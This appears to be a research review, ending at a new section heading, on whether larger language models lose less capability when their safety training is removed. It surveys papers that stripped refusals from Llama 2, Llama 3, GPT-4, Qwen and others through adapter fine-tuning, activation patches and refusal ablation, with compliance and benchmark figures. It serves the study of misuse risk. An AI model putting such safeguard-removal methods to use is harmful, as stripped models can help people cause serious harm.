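*Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) looked for a link between forgetting and how sharply the loss landscape curves in Llama 2 7B. A version with general instruction tuning scored 40.5% on MMLU. Further training on reasoning problems reduced that to 33.5%, and further training on text simplification reduced it to 23.3%. Versions that had forgotten more had sharper loss landscapes. This is a correlation across only three models, and the measurements came after the forgetting, so the sharpness could be a result of the extra training rather than a cause of the forgetting.

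Deliberately making the landscape flatter gives better evidence. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) does this in two parts at each training step. It first finds the small change to the weights that would raise the loss most, then adjusts the original weights to lower the loss at that changed position. In the 7B model, ordinary training on the reasoning problems lowered scores by an average of 6.7 points across four groups of tests, while training with SAM raised them by 0.3 points. However, to keep the amount of computation equal, Li and colleagues let the ordinary runs go through the data twice and the SAM runs only once, so some of the benefit may come from the shorter training.

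*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* has a cleaner test, because it applies SAM before fine-tuning begins. It continued the pretraining of a 1B model for 50 billion tokens, either in the usual way or with SAM, and the two versions scored almost the same on general tests (43.2 and 42.9). After fine-tuning that taught both the same amount, the SAM version had forgotten 31% less when the new material was mathematics and 35% less when it was instructions, but no less when it was text about music. Flatness seems to protect abilities, though not against every kind of fine-tuning.

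For flatness to explain an advantage of scale, larger models would also have to be flatter. These two papers can't establish that, because the flatness measurements come from a 7B model in one and from 60M models in the other. When Li and colleagues did compare sizes, they found more forgetting in larger models. On MMLU, a 1.1B model lost 0.5% of its score after ordinary training on the reasoning problems, the 7B model lost 23% and a 13B model lost 41%. The 1.1B result is uninformative, since that model started at 23.2%, already below chance. The other two are worth a closer look:

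| Tests | Llama 2 7B, before → after | Llama 2 13B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 40.5 → 31.1 | 48.2 → 28.2 |
| Reading and understanding | 58.7 → 50.7 | 69.9 → 61.9 |
| Reasoning | 63.3 → 61.1 | 64.4 → 64.1 |
| Science exam | 45.1 → 38.0 | 63.7 → 54.6 |

Even after correcting for chance, the 13B model lost more on MMLU than the 7B model did (86% of its margin above guessing, compared with 61%), and it finished with the lower score. On the other three groups, both models lost an average of 5.8 points. The MMLU result is an exception to the idea that larger models forget less, but it comes from one test and one pair of models. Li and colleagues also used the same settings at every size, and a learning rate that suits a 7B model may be too high for a 13B one.

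### Longer pretraining makes models more fragile

The main reason to doubt that size itself protects a model is that models also differ in how long they train. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied six versions of OLMo-1B, saved between 0.04 trillion and 3.1 trillion tokens into its pretraining. They fine-tuned each one to follow instructions, choosing the learning rate that gave the best instruction-following.

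Before fine-tuning, the versions with more pretraining were always better. After fine-tuning on 180,000 instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on general tests such as science questions. It matched the version pretrained on half as many tokens, 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

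To find the cause, they pretrained much smaller models (15M to 90M parameters) on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models trained on more tokens. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate on mathematics, code and general questions produced the same pattern. Random noise has no content that could conflict with what a model has learned, so the fragility must come from the pretrained weights.

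Their theoretical explanation uses a simplified network of width d that learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Each feature improves the network but also adds something for a later change to damage. If the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of γ, then learning a feature of strength σ leaves the noisy network worse off once:

σ < 2dγ²

Features learned early in pretraining help the model enough to outweigh the added exposure to damage from fine-tuning. Features learned later are weaker, and eventually each new one does more harm than good.

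Catastrophic overtraining, in which more pretraining leaves a model worse after fine-tuning, is a stricter condition than a rising capability cost. The capability cost compares a model with itself before fine-tuning, so it can rise with every extra pretraining token while the fine-tuned model is still improving. An 8B model may be far from catastrophic overtraining and still lose more in fine-tuning than it would have with less pretraining.

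Curvature explains some of this fragility but probably not all of it. In 30M models, Springer and colleagues found that large changes raised the loss well above what the curvature predicted. In 60M models, *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* found that predictions based on curvature were usually too high. Curvature is therefore a poor guide to the exact damage from a long or aggressive fine-tuning run.

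Rofin and colleagues argue that the number of tokens is not the only cause. Developers usually lower the learning rate as pretraining goes on, which lets the weights settle into a sharper part of the loss landscape. Two of the models they studied, SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, had a constant learning rate for most of pretraining and a lower one near the end. Sharpness stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. The timing suggests a causal link, but Rofin and colleagues say they can't claim one.

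This is a plausible objection to the OLMo-1B result, because the saved versions came from a single run and had different learning rates. It is a weaker objection to the results for the smaller models, where the learning rate fell to zero in every run and fragility still increased with the number of tokens. But the longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, so even that experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of more tokens from the effect of low rates.

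Fragility also depends on how the model is fine-tuned. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) repeated the OLMo-1B experiment with a gradual change from the pretraining objective to the new one, and also with some pretraining text mixed in throughout. Both methods reduced the penalty for longer pretraining. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) studied a related fragility, in which a small disturbance during fine-tuning leads the model to a different solution. Longer pretraining did not consistently make language models more stable, and sometimes made them less stable.

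### Separating size from length of training

Comparing models of different sizes from a family trained on the same text mixes the effect of size with the effect of training tokens per parameter. Springer and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter. A 70B model trained on the same number of tokens would have 214 per parameter.

Experiments on small models provide some evidence for both effects. Bethune and colleagues kept the number of tokens per parameter roughly constant and still found that forgetting fell with size, so length of training can't explain their trend. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* held model size at 60M parameters and extended pretraining from 12 billion to 192 billion tokens, or from 200 to 3,200 tokens per parameter. That range includes the ratios of both the 8B and the 70B model. Under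 ordinary pretraining, the models became steadily more sensitive to fine-tuning as they trained on more tokens. In a typical model family the two effects would add up, so a trend across the family would overstate the effect of size.

Springer and colleagues saw no catastrophic overtraining in 7B models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, while OLMo-1B began to decline after about 2.5 trillion. Size may have protected the 7B models, or they may not have been trained for long enough to decline. They were trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 2,500 for OLMo-1B when its decline began.

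An experiment that separates the two has to vary them independently. A complete version would use two sizes and two ratios:

| Model | 214 tokens per parameter | 1,875 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.2 trillion tokens | 1.9 trillion tokens |
| 8B | 1.7 trillion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |

All four models would need the same mix of text, the same safety training and comparable learning-rate decay at the end of pretraining. Researchers would then fine-tune away each model's safety training several times, updating the same share of weights in every run and stopping at the same compliance rate. Comparing the 1B and 8B models within a column would show the effect of size, and comparing the two columns within a row would show the effect of longer training. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* includes the closest existing comparison, covering 20M, 60M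 and 150M models at 800 tokens per parameter, but it was designed to compare pretraining methods, and its fine-tuning taught ordinary skills such as coding.

Repeating the full design with a 70B model would require much more compute, since 1,875 tokens per parameter comes to 131 trillion tokens. A smaller test would remove the safety training from the ordinary 70B model and two 8B models, one pretrained on 15 trillion tokens and the other on 1.7 trillion. If the 8B model with less pretraining lost as little ability as the 70B model, the difference in tokens per parameter would be enough to explain the gap between the ordinary 8B and 70B models. If it lost as much as the other 8B model, size would have to explain the gap.

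## Reports of safety training removed from single models, 7B to 70B

In 2023 and 2024, several teams removed the safety training from well-known models to show how little it protects a model once others can fine-tune it. Where teams reported a price, each run cost less than $250. Most teams tested general ability before and after, and at 70B, scores on standard exams barely changed.

### Llama 2

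*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reports the best-known result. They trained adapters to remove the safety training from all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat, the conversational version of Meta's Llama 2: 7B, 13B and 70B. With its adapter, the 70B model refused 5 of 520 harmful requests. On a second set of 783 requests, the original 70B model refused 618, and the model with the adapter refused 3, or 4 according to a person who read every answer.

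Its MMLU score rose from 62% to 63%, and its HellaSwag score from 82% to 83%. Because of rounding, each rise could be anything from almost zero to almost 2 points. If Lermen and colleagues ran the full tests, an unpaired comparison has a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 points. So the stripped model probably didn't improve, but a real loss of much more than 1 point on either test is also unlikely.

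For the 7B and 13B models, Lermen and colleagues provide a chart and describe performance as generally similar, without claiming that the loss depends on size. Their post, *LoRA fine-tuning efficiently undoes safety training* (2023), does report that the larger stripped models gave more relevant and better reasoned answers than the smaller ones. It gives one example, a request to which the 7B model replied with a confused and repetitive plan. But a 70B model writes better than a 7B model before stripping too, so comparing stripped models with each other doesn't show how much either one lost.

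The paper's appendix gives more exact figures for Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model. Its scores fell from 68.34% to 67.64% on MMLU and from 85.91% to 85.25% on HellaSwag. Lermen and colleagues treat this as no effect, and neither loss is distinguishable from zero in an unpaired comparison, though they might be in a paired one. If removing the safety training changed the result on 14% of the questions, the typical rate for compressed models, the margin of error on MMLU would be about 0.6 points, slightly less than the 0.7-point loss. A small real loss is at least as plausible as none.

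In a separate project, *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) removed the safety training from the 13B version of Llama 2-Chat. Its refusal rate on the same 520 requests fell from 99% to 2%. The modified model did slightly worse than the original on most of eight standard benchmarks and slightly better on one, and Gade and colleagues call the two models' performance broadly similar.

They also had a person rate how helpful the answers to 783 harmful requests were. The stripped model's average was between "moderately" and "very" helpful, higher than that of another 13B Llama 2 model whose developers had trained it without refusals. These ratings measure the quality of written answers, but they can't show whether removing the safety training reduced the model's capability, because the original model refused almost everything and so provides no baseline. A before-and-after test of writing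 therefore has to use harmless requests.

### Eight models of 7B and 13B

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, published the fullest set of scores from this period. They stripped eight models from five organizations. Before stripping, the models complied with between 0% and 25.5% of 200 harmful requests, and afterwards with at least 98%. Six tests covered knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, languages other than English, reading and common sense. Three of the model families included both a 7B and a 13B version:

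| Average of six tests | 7B, before → after | Change | 13B, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 47.2 → 47.3 | +0.1 | 55.8 → 55.1 | −0.7 |
| Baichuan 2 | 49.1 → 48.4 | −0.7 | 57.1 → 57.5 | +0.4 |
| Vicuna | 49.5 → 48.5 | −1.0 | 55.1 → 55.0 | −0.1 |

The 13B model did better than the 7B model in two families and worse in the third, and no average changed by more than a point. (The six scores for the stripped Baichuan 2 13B actually average 57.7, but this doesn't affect the comparison.) Even a clear pattern would have been hard to interpret, because Yang and colleagues trained the 7B models for more epochs than the 13B models.

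Scores on single tests changed more than the averages did. Baichuan 2 7B's average fell by only 0.7 points, but the model gained 7.9 points on the reasoning test and lost 4.7 on the multilingual test and 6.3 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. PIQA has two options per question, so random guessing scores 50%, and the fall from 74.1% to 67.8% is about a quarter of the model's score above chance.

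Yang and colleagues suggest that the gains may come from abilities that safety training had held back. That's possible, but the reasoning test requires an exact match with the expected answer, so a change in how the model words its answers could also raise the score.

Unlike the Llama 2 projects, this one tested free-form writing directly. Yang and colleagues gave the models 780 harmless prompts and had GPT-4 and an automatic scoring model compare the answers from before and after stripping. They found no obvious difference. On one of the four sets of prompts, GPT-4's preferences matched a person's 95% of the time. This is useful evidence that models can still write well after stripping, but it isn't very precise. With 780 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the test could miss a slight decline.

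The capability loss also depended on how much fine-tuning the model received. Llama 2 13B's scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell as more data was used to remove its safety training. The figures in the table therefore describe one amount of fine-tuning, and more would probably have reduced the same models' capabilities further.

### Llama 3

In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) tested three methods of removing safety training on the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3: training an adapter, training a small patch to the model's internal activations, and refusal ablation. For refusal ablation, Volkov used weights that other researchers had produced. Compliance rose from at most 40% to at least 77% in six of seven categories of harmful request.

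To save time, Volkov measured general ability with shortened versions of six standard tests, which use about 100 questions each to estimate the full score. The averages below are calculated from the published scores:

| | 8B, six tests | 70B, six tests | 8B, mathematics only | 70B, mathematics only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 66.2 | 76.6 | 76.0 | 91.6 |
| Change with adapter | −1.5 | −0.7 | −8.3 | −4.6 |
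| Change with activation patch | −0.5 | −1.4 | −5.5 | −7.7 |
| Change with refusal ablation | −1.6 | −0.2 | −4.5 | +0.9 |

Volkov describes the loss as minimal, which seems fair for the averages. The 70B model lost less than the 8B model with two of the methods and more with the third, so this is at most weak evidence that larger models lose less.

The shortened tests are too noisy to settle the question. The original 8B model scored 58.0% on the shortened MMLU, but Volkov reports an MMLU score of about 68% for it elsewhere in the paper. Comparing models on the same questions removes only some of this error. The 8B model's score on WinoGrande, a common-sense test, rose by more than 4 points after both kinds of fine-tuning. Removing safety training is unlikely to have improved its common sense that much, so changes of 4 or 5 points on one of these tests are probably noise.

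The paper's compliance test also provides some evidence about capability. One category consists of 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text, and an answer counts only if the text is right. Volkov points out that success here depends on capability as well as willingness. With the adapter, the success rate fell from 27% to 17% for the 8B model and from 33% to 32% for the 70B model. With the activation patch, it fell to 2% or less for both. The patched models may have lost the ability to recall long passages, or they may only have become less inclined to quote. None of the six general tests would detect either change.

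### Losses in mathematics

In the mathematics column, both kinds of fine-tuning lowered the score at both sizes, by 4.6 to 8.3 points. The four results come from the same small set of questions, so they are not independent evidence. But Yang and colleagues used the full version of the test, GSM8K, and scores fell in seven of their eight models, by up to 3 points. The exception was Falcon 7B, which solved less than 5% of the problems both before and after fine-tuning. If removing safety training had no effect and the models were independent, scores would fall in seven or more of the eight models about 4% of the time.

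Larger models did not clearly keep more of their capability in these reports. In Yang and colleagues' results, the larger Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 models lost more points on GSM8K than the smaller ones (2.5 against 0.4, and 3.0 against 0.8), while the smaller Vicuna model lost more than the larger one. For the two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, the average loss in points was similar at 8B and 70B, but errors increased by a larger percentage at 70B. The 8B model's errors increased by 23% and 35%. The 70B model made far fewer errors to begin with, and they increased by 54% with the adapter and 92% with the activation patch.

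Unlike most of the other tests, GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution instead of choosing an option. An error at any step can make the answer wrong, which may make the test more sensitive to slight damage. It is also more sensitive to how answers are extracted, as Singh's GSM8K example showed, so some lost points may not reflect lost mathematical skill.

### GPT-4

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, tested a more capable model than any of these. GPT-4 is not open-weight, so they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service. They did the same with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. After fine-tuning, GPT-4 answered 95% of 59 prohibited requests, up from 7%.

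| Test | GPT-4, before → after | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 82.0 → 81.3 | 69.0 → 68.7 |
| AGIEval (human exams) | 53.3 → 51.4 | 39.2 → 39.7 |
| WinoGrande | 85.1 → 82.1 | 54.9 → 55.2 |
| GSM8K | 37 → 35 | 2 → 3 |

A fifth measure, of how informative the answers were, went up for both models. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned GPT-4 kept its usefulness. It remained far ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it scored lower than before fine-tuning on all four tests in the table. On WinoGrande its error rate rose by a fifth, from 14.9% to 17.9%.

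This comparison is a poor test of whether scale protects ability, although the stronger model's reported scores fell more, contrary to that idea. WinoGrande has two options per question, so GPT-3.5 Turbo started only 5 points above chance, and its starting score on GSM8K was just 2%, which left almost no room for a loss. Zhan and colleagues' scoring probably missed many correct GSM8K answers, since the much weaker Llama 2 13B scored 43% in Yang and colleagues' tests. On MMLU, where both models started well above chance, the losses were 0.7 and 0.3 points, too small to distinguish. OpenAI hasn't published the parameter count of either model, so even a clear difference could not be tied to scale.

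### From single successes to a trend

Small capability losses were part of what these teams were trying to achieve. Volkov's stated aim was to reduce refusals without degrading other kinds of performance. *BadLlama*, the Llama 2-Chat 70B paper and *Badllama 3* are also a series from one organization, Palisade Research, and the first two argue that developers should weigh the risk of fine-tuning before they release a model's weights. That argument is stronger if the model remains capable after its safety training is removed. A run that removed the refusals but ruined the model would have failed as a demonstration, and the team would have had good reason to adjust the procedure and try again.

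One success is enough to prove that someone can remove a 70B model's safety training with almost no measured loss of capability, so this kind of selection doesn't weaken that claim. Gade described the BadLlama work similarly in an online comment, as partly a baseline that shows what is possible with given resources. A well-tuned run is also more relevant than a typical one for assessing what a competent attacker could do.

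Selective reporting of runs is a much bigger problem for a claim about scale. Suppose an 8B model loses several points of capability in most runs that remove its safety training, and a 70B model does so in very few. A team that kept adjusting until the loss was small would publish nearly the same result for both. The larger model's advantage would show up in the number of failed attempts, which these papers don't compare across sizes.

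Combining results from different papers also reveals little about whether larger models lose less capability. For Llama 2 on MMLU, Yang and colleagues report changes of +0.4 points at 7B and −0.1 at 13B, and Lermen and colleagues report about +1 at 70B. Yang and colleagues trained all the weights, while Lermen and colleagues trained adapters on different data, so any difference could come from the procedure. And if the 7B model lost nothing measurable, the 70B model can't be shown to lose less. These results fit the idea that refusals are shallow and can be removed with little capability loss at any size, but they would look the same if the test missed the damage.

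Dutta and colleagues found that exams can miss a decline in compressed models' free-form writing, so an unchanged MMLU score at 70B doesn't rule out worse answers. Harmful answers from the Llama 3 models with safety training removed looked "reasonably good to the naked eye", but Volkov left measuring their quality against the original's to a later version. Yang and colleagues checked writing on harmless prompts, but only in models up to 13B.

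## Comparisons of several sizes under one procedure

A few later studies applied the same procedure and tests to models of several sizes. In the largest, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organization in Berkeley, removed the refusals of Llama 3 models with 1B to 405B parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5B to 72B.

The researchers fine-tuned each model in three ways. One run used harmful requests with compliant answers, as a deliberate attacker would. The other two used only safe answers, one with a small set and one with a larger set, because ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken refusals. They also used refusal ablation to make another version of most models. For every version, they measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, compliance with 1,111 open-ended requests about biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and the quality of answers to 100 harmless trivia questions.

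### Knowledge held up better than writing

Fine-tuning on harmful examples barely changed WMDP accuracy. Scores in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity stayed within 2 points of the original for all the Llama models and for the Qwen models from 1.5B up. Only the 0.5B Qwen model lost more (6 points in biology and 5 in chemistry). It is a poor example of removing safety training, since it answered 74% of the biology requests before fine-tuning and only 51% afterwards.

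The trivia answers got worse. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, graded them for quality. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) say in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, a summary on FAR.AI's website, that the grade is independent of truthfulness. A fluent wrong answer can score well, so the test measures writing more than knowledge of trivia. The table gives each model's average grade out of 100 as released, then the change in points after each procedure.

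| Model | As released | Harmful examples | Safe examples, small set | Safe examples, larger set | Refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 80 | −22 | −15 | −7 | +1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89 | −15 | −16 | −13 | −2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93 | −23 | −10 | −12 | −1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96 | −11 | −11 | −8 | −1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97 | −13 | −10 | −7 | +1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97 | −5 | −6 | −8 | none made |
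| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 69 | −14 | −13 | −12 | none made |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 87 | −18 | −19 | −16 | −5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93 | −5 | −6 | −16 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95 | −7 | −12 | −11 | −1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97 | −8 | −11 | −13 | 0 |

Dombrowski and colleagues report that models typically lose 10 to 30 points after fine-tuning, with smaller losses in larger models, but their detailed scores show losses of 5 to 23 points. Across the three kinds of fine-tuning, the Llama models lost an average of about 15 points at 1B, 3B and 8B, 10 points at 70B and 6 at 405B. No other published comparison more clearly supports the idea that larger models lose less.

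The trend isn't smooth, though. With harmful examples, the 8B model lost the most, and with the larger safe set, the 1B model lost no more than the 70B and 405B models. The trend also depends on the measure. As a share of the starting grade, the loss with harmful examples fell from 28% at 1B to 5% at 405B. But the distance from a perfect grade roughly doubled at 1B (from 20 points to 42), more than quadrupled at 8B (from 7 to 30) and nearly tripled at 405B (from 3 to 8), so this measure shows no trend with model size.

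The trivia grades also cast doubt on the steady WMDP scores, since Llama 3.1 8B lost 23 points of quality with harmful examples but none on WMDP biology. In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues compared several capability tests across 48 combinations of a model and a stripping method and found that WMDP was a weak stand-in for general ability. When MMLU-Pro fell by 10% or more, WMDP tended to fall by less, so a steady WMDP score does not rule out a loss of general ability.

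### Qwen2.5 levels off at 7B

The Qwen family fits only part of the Llama pattern. Its average capability loss over the three kinds of fine-tuning was 13 points at 0.5B, 18 at 1.5B, 9 at 7B, 10 at 32B and 11 at 72B. The loss did not shrink further between 7B and 72B, despite the tenfold increase in size.

The two families also differ at the same size. When fine-tuned on harmful examples, Qwen2.5 7B lost 5 points and Llama 3.1 8B lost 23. That 18-point gap is as large as the difference between the 8B and 405B Llama models. The Qwen model lost less even though it also refused less afterwards, answering 98% of the biology requests against 73% for the Llama model.

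In one condition, the larger Qwen models lost more accuracy on WMDP than the smaller ones. After training on the larger safe set, accuracy in cybersecurity fell from 61% to 53% at 32B and from 63% to 54% at 72B, but only from 53% to 52% at 7B. The two large models lost 22% and 24% of their score above the guessing rate, and the 7B model lost 4%. WMDP has nearly 4,000 questions in three subjects, so drops of 8 and 9 points are unlikely to be random variation. The two 70B Llama models had smaller losses, of 4 or 5 points in chemistry and 3 in cybersecurity, while the 8B model lost at most 1.

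An attacker has no reason to prefer that condition, since training on harmful examples removed these Qwen models' refusals about as well and left their WMDP scores almost unchanged. But the result shows that a large model can lose more capability than a small one when the training is longer or less well suited to it.

### What else changed with size

A test with 100 questions is too small for most of these comparisons. If each answer were graded pass or fail, the 405B model's 5-point loss would have a 95% margin of error of about 6 points, so the true loss could be zero. The 8B model lost 18 points more than the 405B model, with a margin of about 12, so that difference is probably real for those two runs. The losses of the 8B model and Llama 3.3 70B differ by 10 points, with a margin of 13. Graded answers and matched questions would narrow these margins somewhat. The margins don't cover variation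 between runs, and the published results list one run per model and condition.

The Llama models in the main comparison also come from three releases: 3.2 for the 1B and 3B models, 3.1 for the 8B and 405B, and 3.3 for the 70B. Meta may have changed the training between releases, but Dombrowski and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B and put its scores in an appendix. With harmful examples, the 8B, 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 lost 23, 11 and 5 points. The mixture of releases therefore doesn't explain the trend from 8B up, although the three models still differ in how many pretraining tokens they had per parameter.

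The 405B model didn't fit on the team's eight GPUs at full precision, so they wrote separate training code for it and stored each weight in 8 bits. They also put adapters on more of its weight matrices than in the other models. More adapters are unlikely to reduce the damage, so that difference probably doesn't explain the model's small capability loss. The effect of the 8-bit weights is harder to guess.

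The learning rate is a more serious problem. In the runs with harmful examples, the 70B and 405B Llama models were trained at lower rates than the three smaller ones. Rofin and colleagues found that lower rates did less damage to a model that learned its new task equally well, so they may explain part of the large Llama models' advantage. The three largest Qwen models were all trained at the same rate, and among them the larger models had no advantage.

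Learning rate doesn't explain all of the differences. Qwen2.5 1.5B had a lower rate than the 7B model and still lost more, which suggests that something about very small models makes them fragile. Llama 3.3 70B and the 405B model had the same rate in the runs with harmful examples, and the 405B model lost 8 points less, though the margin of error on that difference is about 10 points. The adapters also had the same rank and placement at every size except 405B, so they made up a smaller share of the parameters in the larger models.

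Fine-tuning on harmful examples brought the 1B Llama model to 58% compliance on biology requests and the 405B model to 80%. The 1B model lost more quality even though its refusals were removed less completely. If Dombrowski and colleagues had trained both models to the same compliance rate, the 405B model's advantage would probably have been larger.

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all the quality grades. A fine-tuned model picks up the style of its examples, and Haiku may have graded this change of style as a loss of quality. If larger models keep their original style better, they would look less damaged for that reason alone. A second judge, or a test with checkable answers, would help separate changes in style from losses of quality.

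### Why the safety gap widens anyway

Dombrowski and colleagues' main finding is that the safety gap widens with scale. They define this gap as the rise in effective dangerous capability (WMDP accuracy times compliance rate) after safety training is removed. The gap would widen even if no model lost any capability in the process.

Suppose that stripping raises compliance from 5% to 95% and leaves accuracy exactly as it was. The gap is then the accuracy multiplied by 0.90:

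small model: 0.55 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.50

large model: 0.85 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.77

The capability cost is zero in both cases, yet the large model's gap is about 50% larger than the small model's. The large model's gap can be larger even if only that model loses accuracy. If its accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.80, its gap would be 0.95 × 0.80 − 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.72. Its accuracy would have to fall to about 0.57, a loss of 28 points, before its gap shrank to the small model's.

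The measured gaps are less regular than the invented ones. These come from the rounded scores for biology, before and after fine-tuning on harmful examples:

| Model | WMDP biology | Compliance | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% → 82% | 39% → 81% | 0.34 |
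| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.65 |

The gap dips at 70B because both 70B models already answered many harmful requests as released, so stripping added less. It doubles between 1B and 405B because larger models know more and the fine-tuning also made them more compliant. The rise in compliance accounts for a third to a half of the increase, depending on which factor is changed first in the calculation, and the rise in accuracy accounts for the rest. Lost knowledge accounts for none of it, since fine-tuning barely changed accuracy at any size.

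The calculation doesn't include loss of writing quality, so the 8B model's gap would be 0.53 whether its answers had lost 23 points of quality or none. Dombrowski and colleagues also point out that they multiply accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by compliance on harmful open-ended ones. A model that handles the harmful questions less well than the harmless ones would look more dangerous than it is.

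The gap is still informative for someone worried about misuse, because it reflects what a model might do once its safety training is stripped away. The stripped 405B model has more knowledge of hazardous biology than the stripped 8B model and writes better answers, and this would be true even if the larger model had lost more capability in the fine-tuning.

### One recipe at 4B, 8B and 14B

A second comparison suggests the opposite. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, removed the safety training from three ordinary chat models and three reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Halloran used the same fine-tuning settings for all six and measured their loss of capability on seven tests, including MMLU and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise formatting instructions.

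| Chat model, before → after fine-tuning | Refusal rate | MMLU | IFEval | Average share lost, seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 99.4 → 24.6 | 70.6 → 65.8 | 86.8 → 54.7 | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.4 → 24.9 | 68.3 → 58.1 | 79.9 → 30.9 | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.5 → 50.8 | 77.6 → 66.8 | 54.6 → 27.6 | 16.4% |

The smallest model lost the least capability. IFEval accounts for much of the loss, but without it the average losses are 7.6%, 13.1% and 10.9%, in the same order. The 14B model lost more than the 4B one even though it still refused half of the harmful requests. Among the reasoning models, the loss grew with size, from 2.8% at 4B to 14.3% at 8B and 14.9% at 14B.

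Each size comes from a different model family or generation, so this comparison can't establish that larger models lose more capability. Family alone can matter a lot: in FAR.AI's tests, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B differed by 18 points in quality. The shared training settings may also have suited the 4B model better than the others.

The choice of procedure can affect capability loss much more than model size does. Yang and colleagues' 7B and 13B models lost at most 1 point on average across six tests after their safety training was removed, while Halloran's 8B model lost 10 points on MMLU alone. The two projects used different models and different training, and no plausible effect of scale between 7B and 14B is large enough to explain that difference.

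Halloran also found that many of the models became less reliable, making more unsupported statements when summarizing a dialogue. The share of summaries with such statements rose from 54.7% to 96.7% in the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, from 34.0% to 67.3% at 4B, and from 30.7% to 78.0% at 14B, so here too the largest model had no advantage.

### Refusal ablation leaves less to compare

Refusal ablation did far less damage than fine-tuning in both studies. In Dombrowski and colleagues' tests, it changed the quality of trivia answers by at most 2 points in every model except Qwen2.5 1.5B, which lost 5. Halloran's three chat models, from smallest to largest, lost an average of 0.6%, 0.0% and 0.3% across the seven tests. If the loss is already close to zero at 4B, a larger model can hardly reduce it further.

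The method partly guarantees this result. It compares many edits and accepts one only if it leaves the model's output on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. Fine-tuning has no such check unless someone adds it. The check also removes difficult cases from the comparison. Dombrowski and colleagues found no edit that passed for Qwen2.5 0.5B and failed to make a good ablated version of the 405B model, so the smallest and largest models in their study are missing from the ablation results.

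*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports similar results for six models from 8B to 32B, tested on 1,000 MMLU questions before and after refusal ablation. Five models' scores changed by less than one percentage point. The sixth and largest model, Qwen3 32B, fell from 74.7% to 72.6%. As a control, a similar edit in a random direction left that model at 74.8%.

The 32B model's 2.1-point loss could still be noise, since the difference between two independent runs on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about 3.8 points. If the edit changed the result on only 5% of the questions, a paired comparison would cut that margin to 1.4 points, and the loss would exceed it. Either way, the larger models show no advantage in either family. The Qwen3 models changed by +0.7 points at 8B, +0.4 at 14B and −2.1 at 32B, and the Gemma 3 models by +0.1 at 12B and −0.2 at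 27B. Formatting probably affects these figures as well, because the scoring read the answer from the first few tokens of the reply, and Qwen3 14B scored lower than Qwen3 8B even before the edit.

The results are less reassuring on harder tests. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four reasoning models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and difficult reasoning puzzles. After refusal ablation, scores fell in all but two comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score. One suggested explanation is that the direction removed by ablation also contributes to some general ability.

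Halloran's reasoning models also lost more than the chat models, by 5.4% at 4B, 1.1% at 8B and 5.5% at 14B. A small fault has more chances to spoil the answer in a long chain of reasoning, much as in the mathematics results for Llama 3. A trivia test or a four-token answer on MMLU would miss this effect. The finding that refusal ablation causes almost no loss of capability therefore applies to easy tests and chat models, and nobody has shown that it holds at any size for models that reason at length.

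### How a utility cap hides the cost

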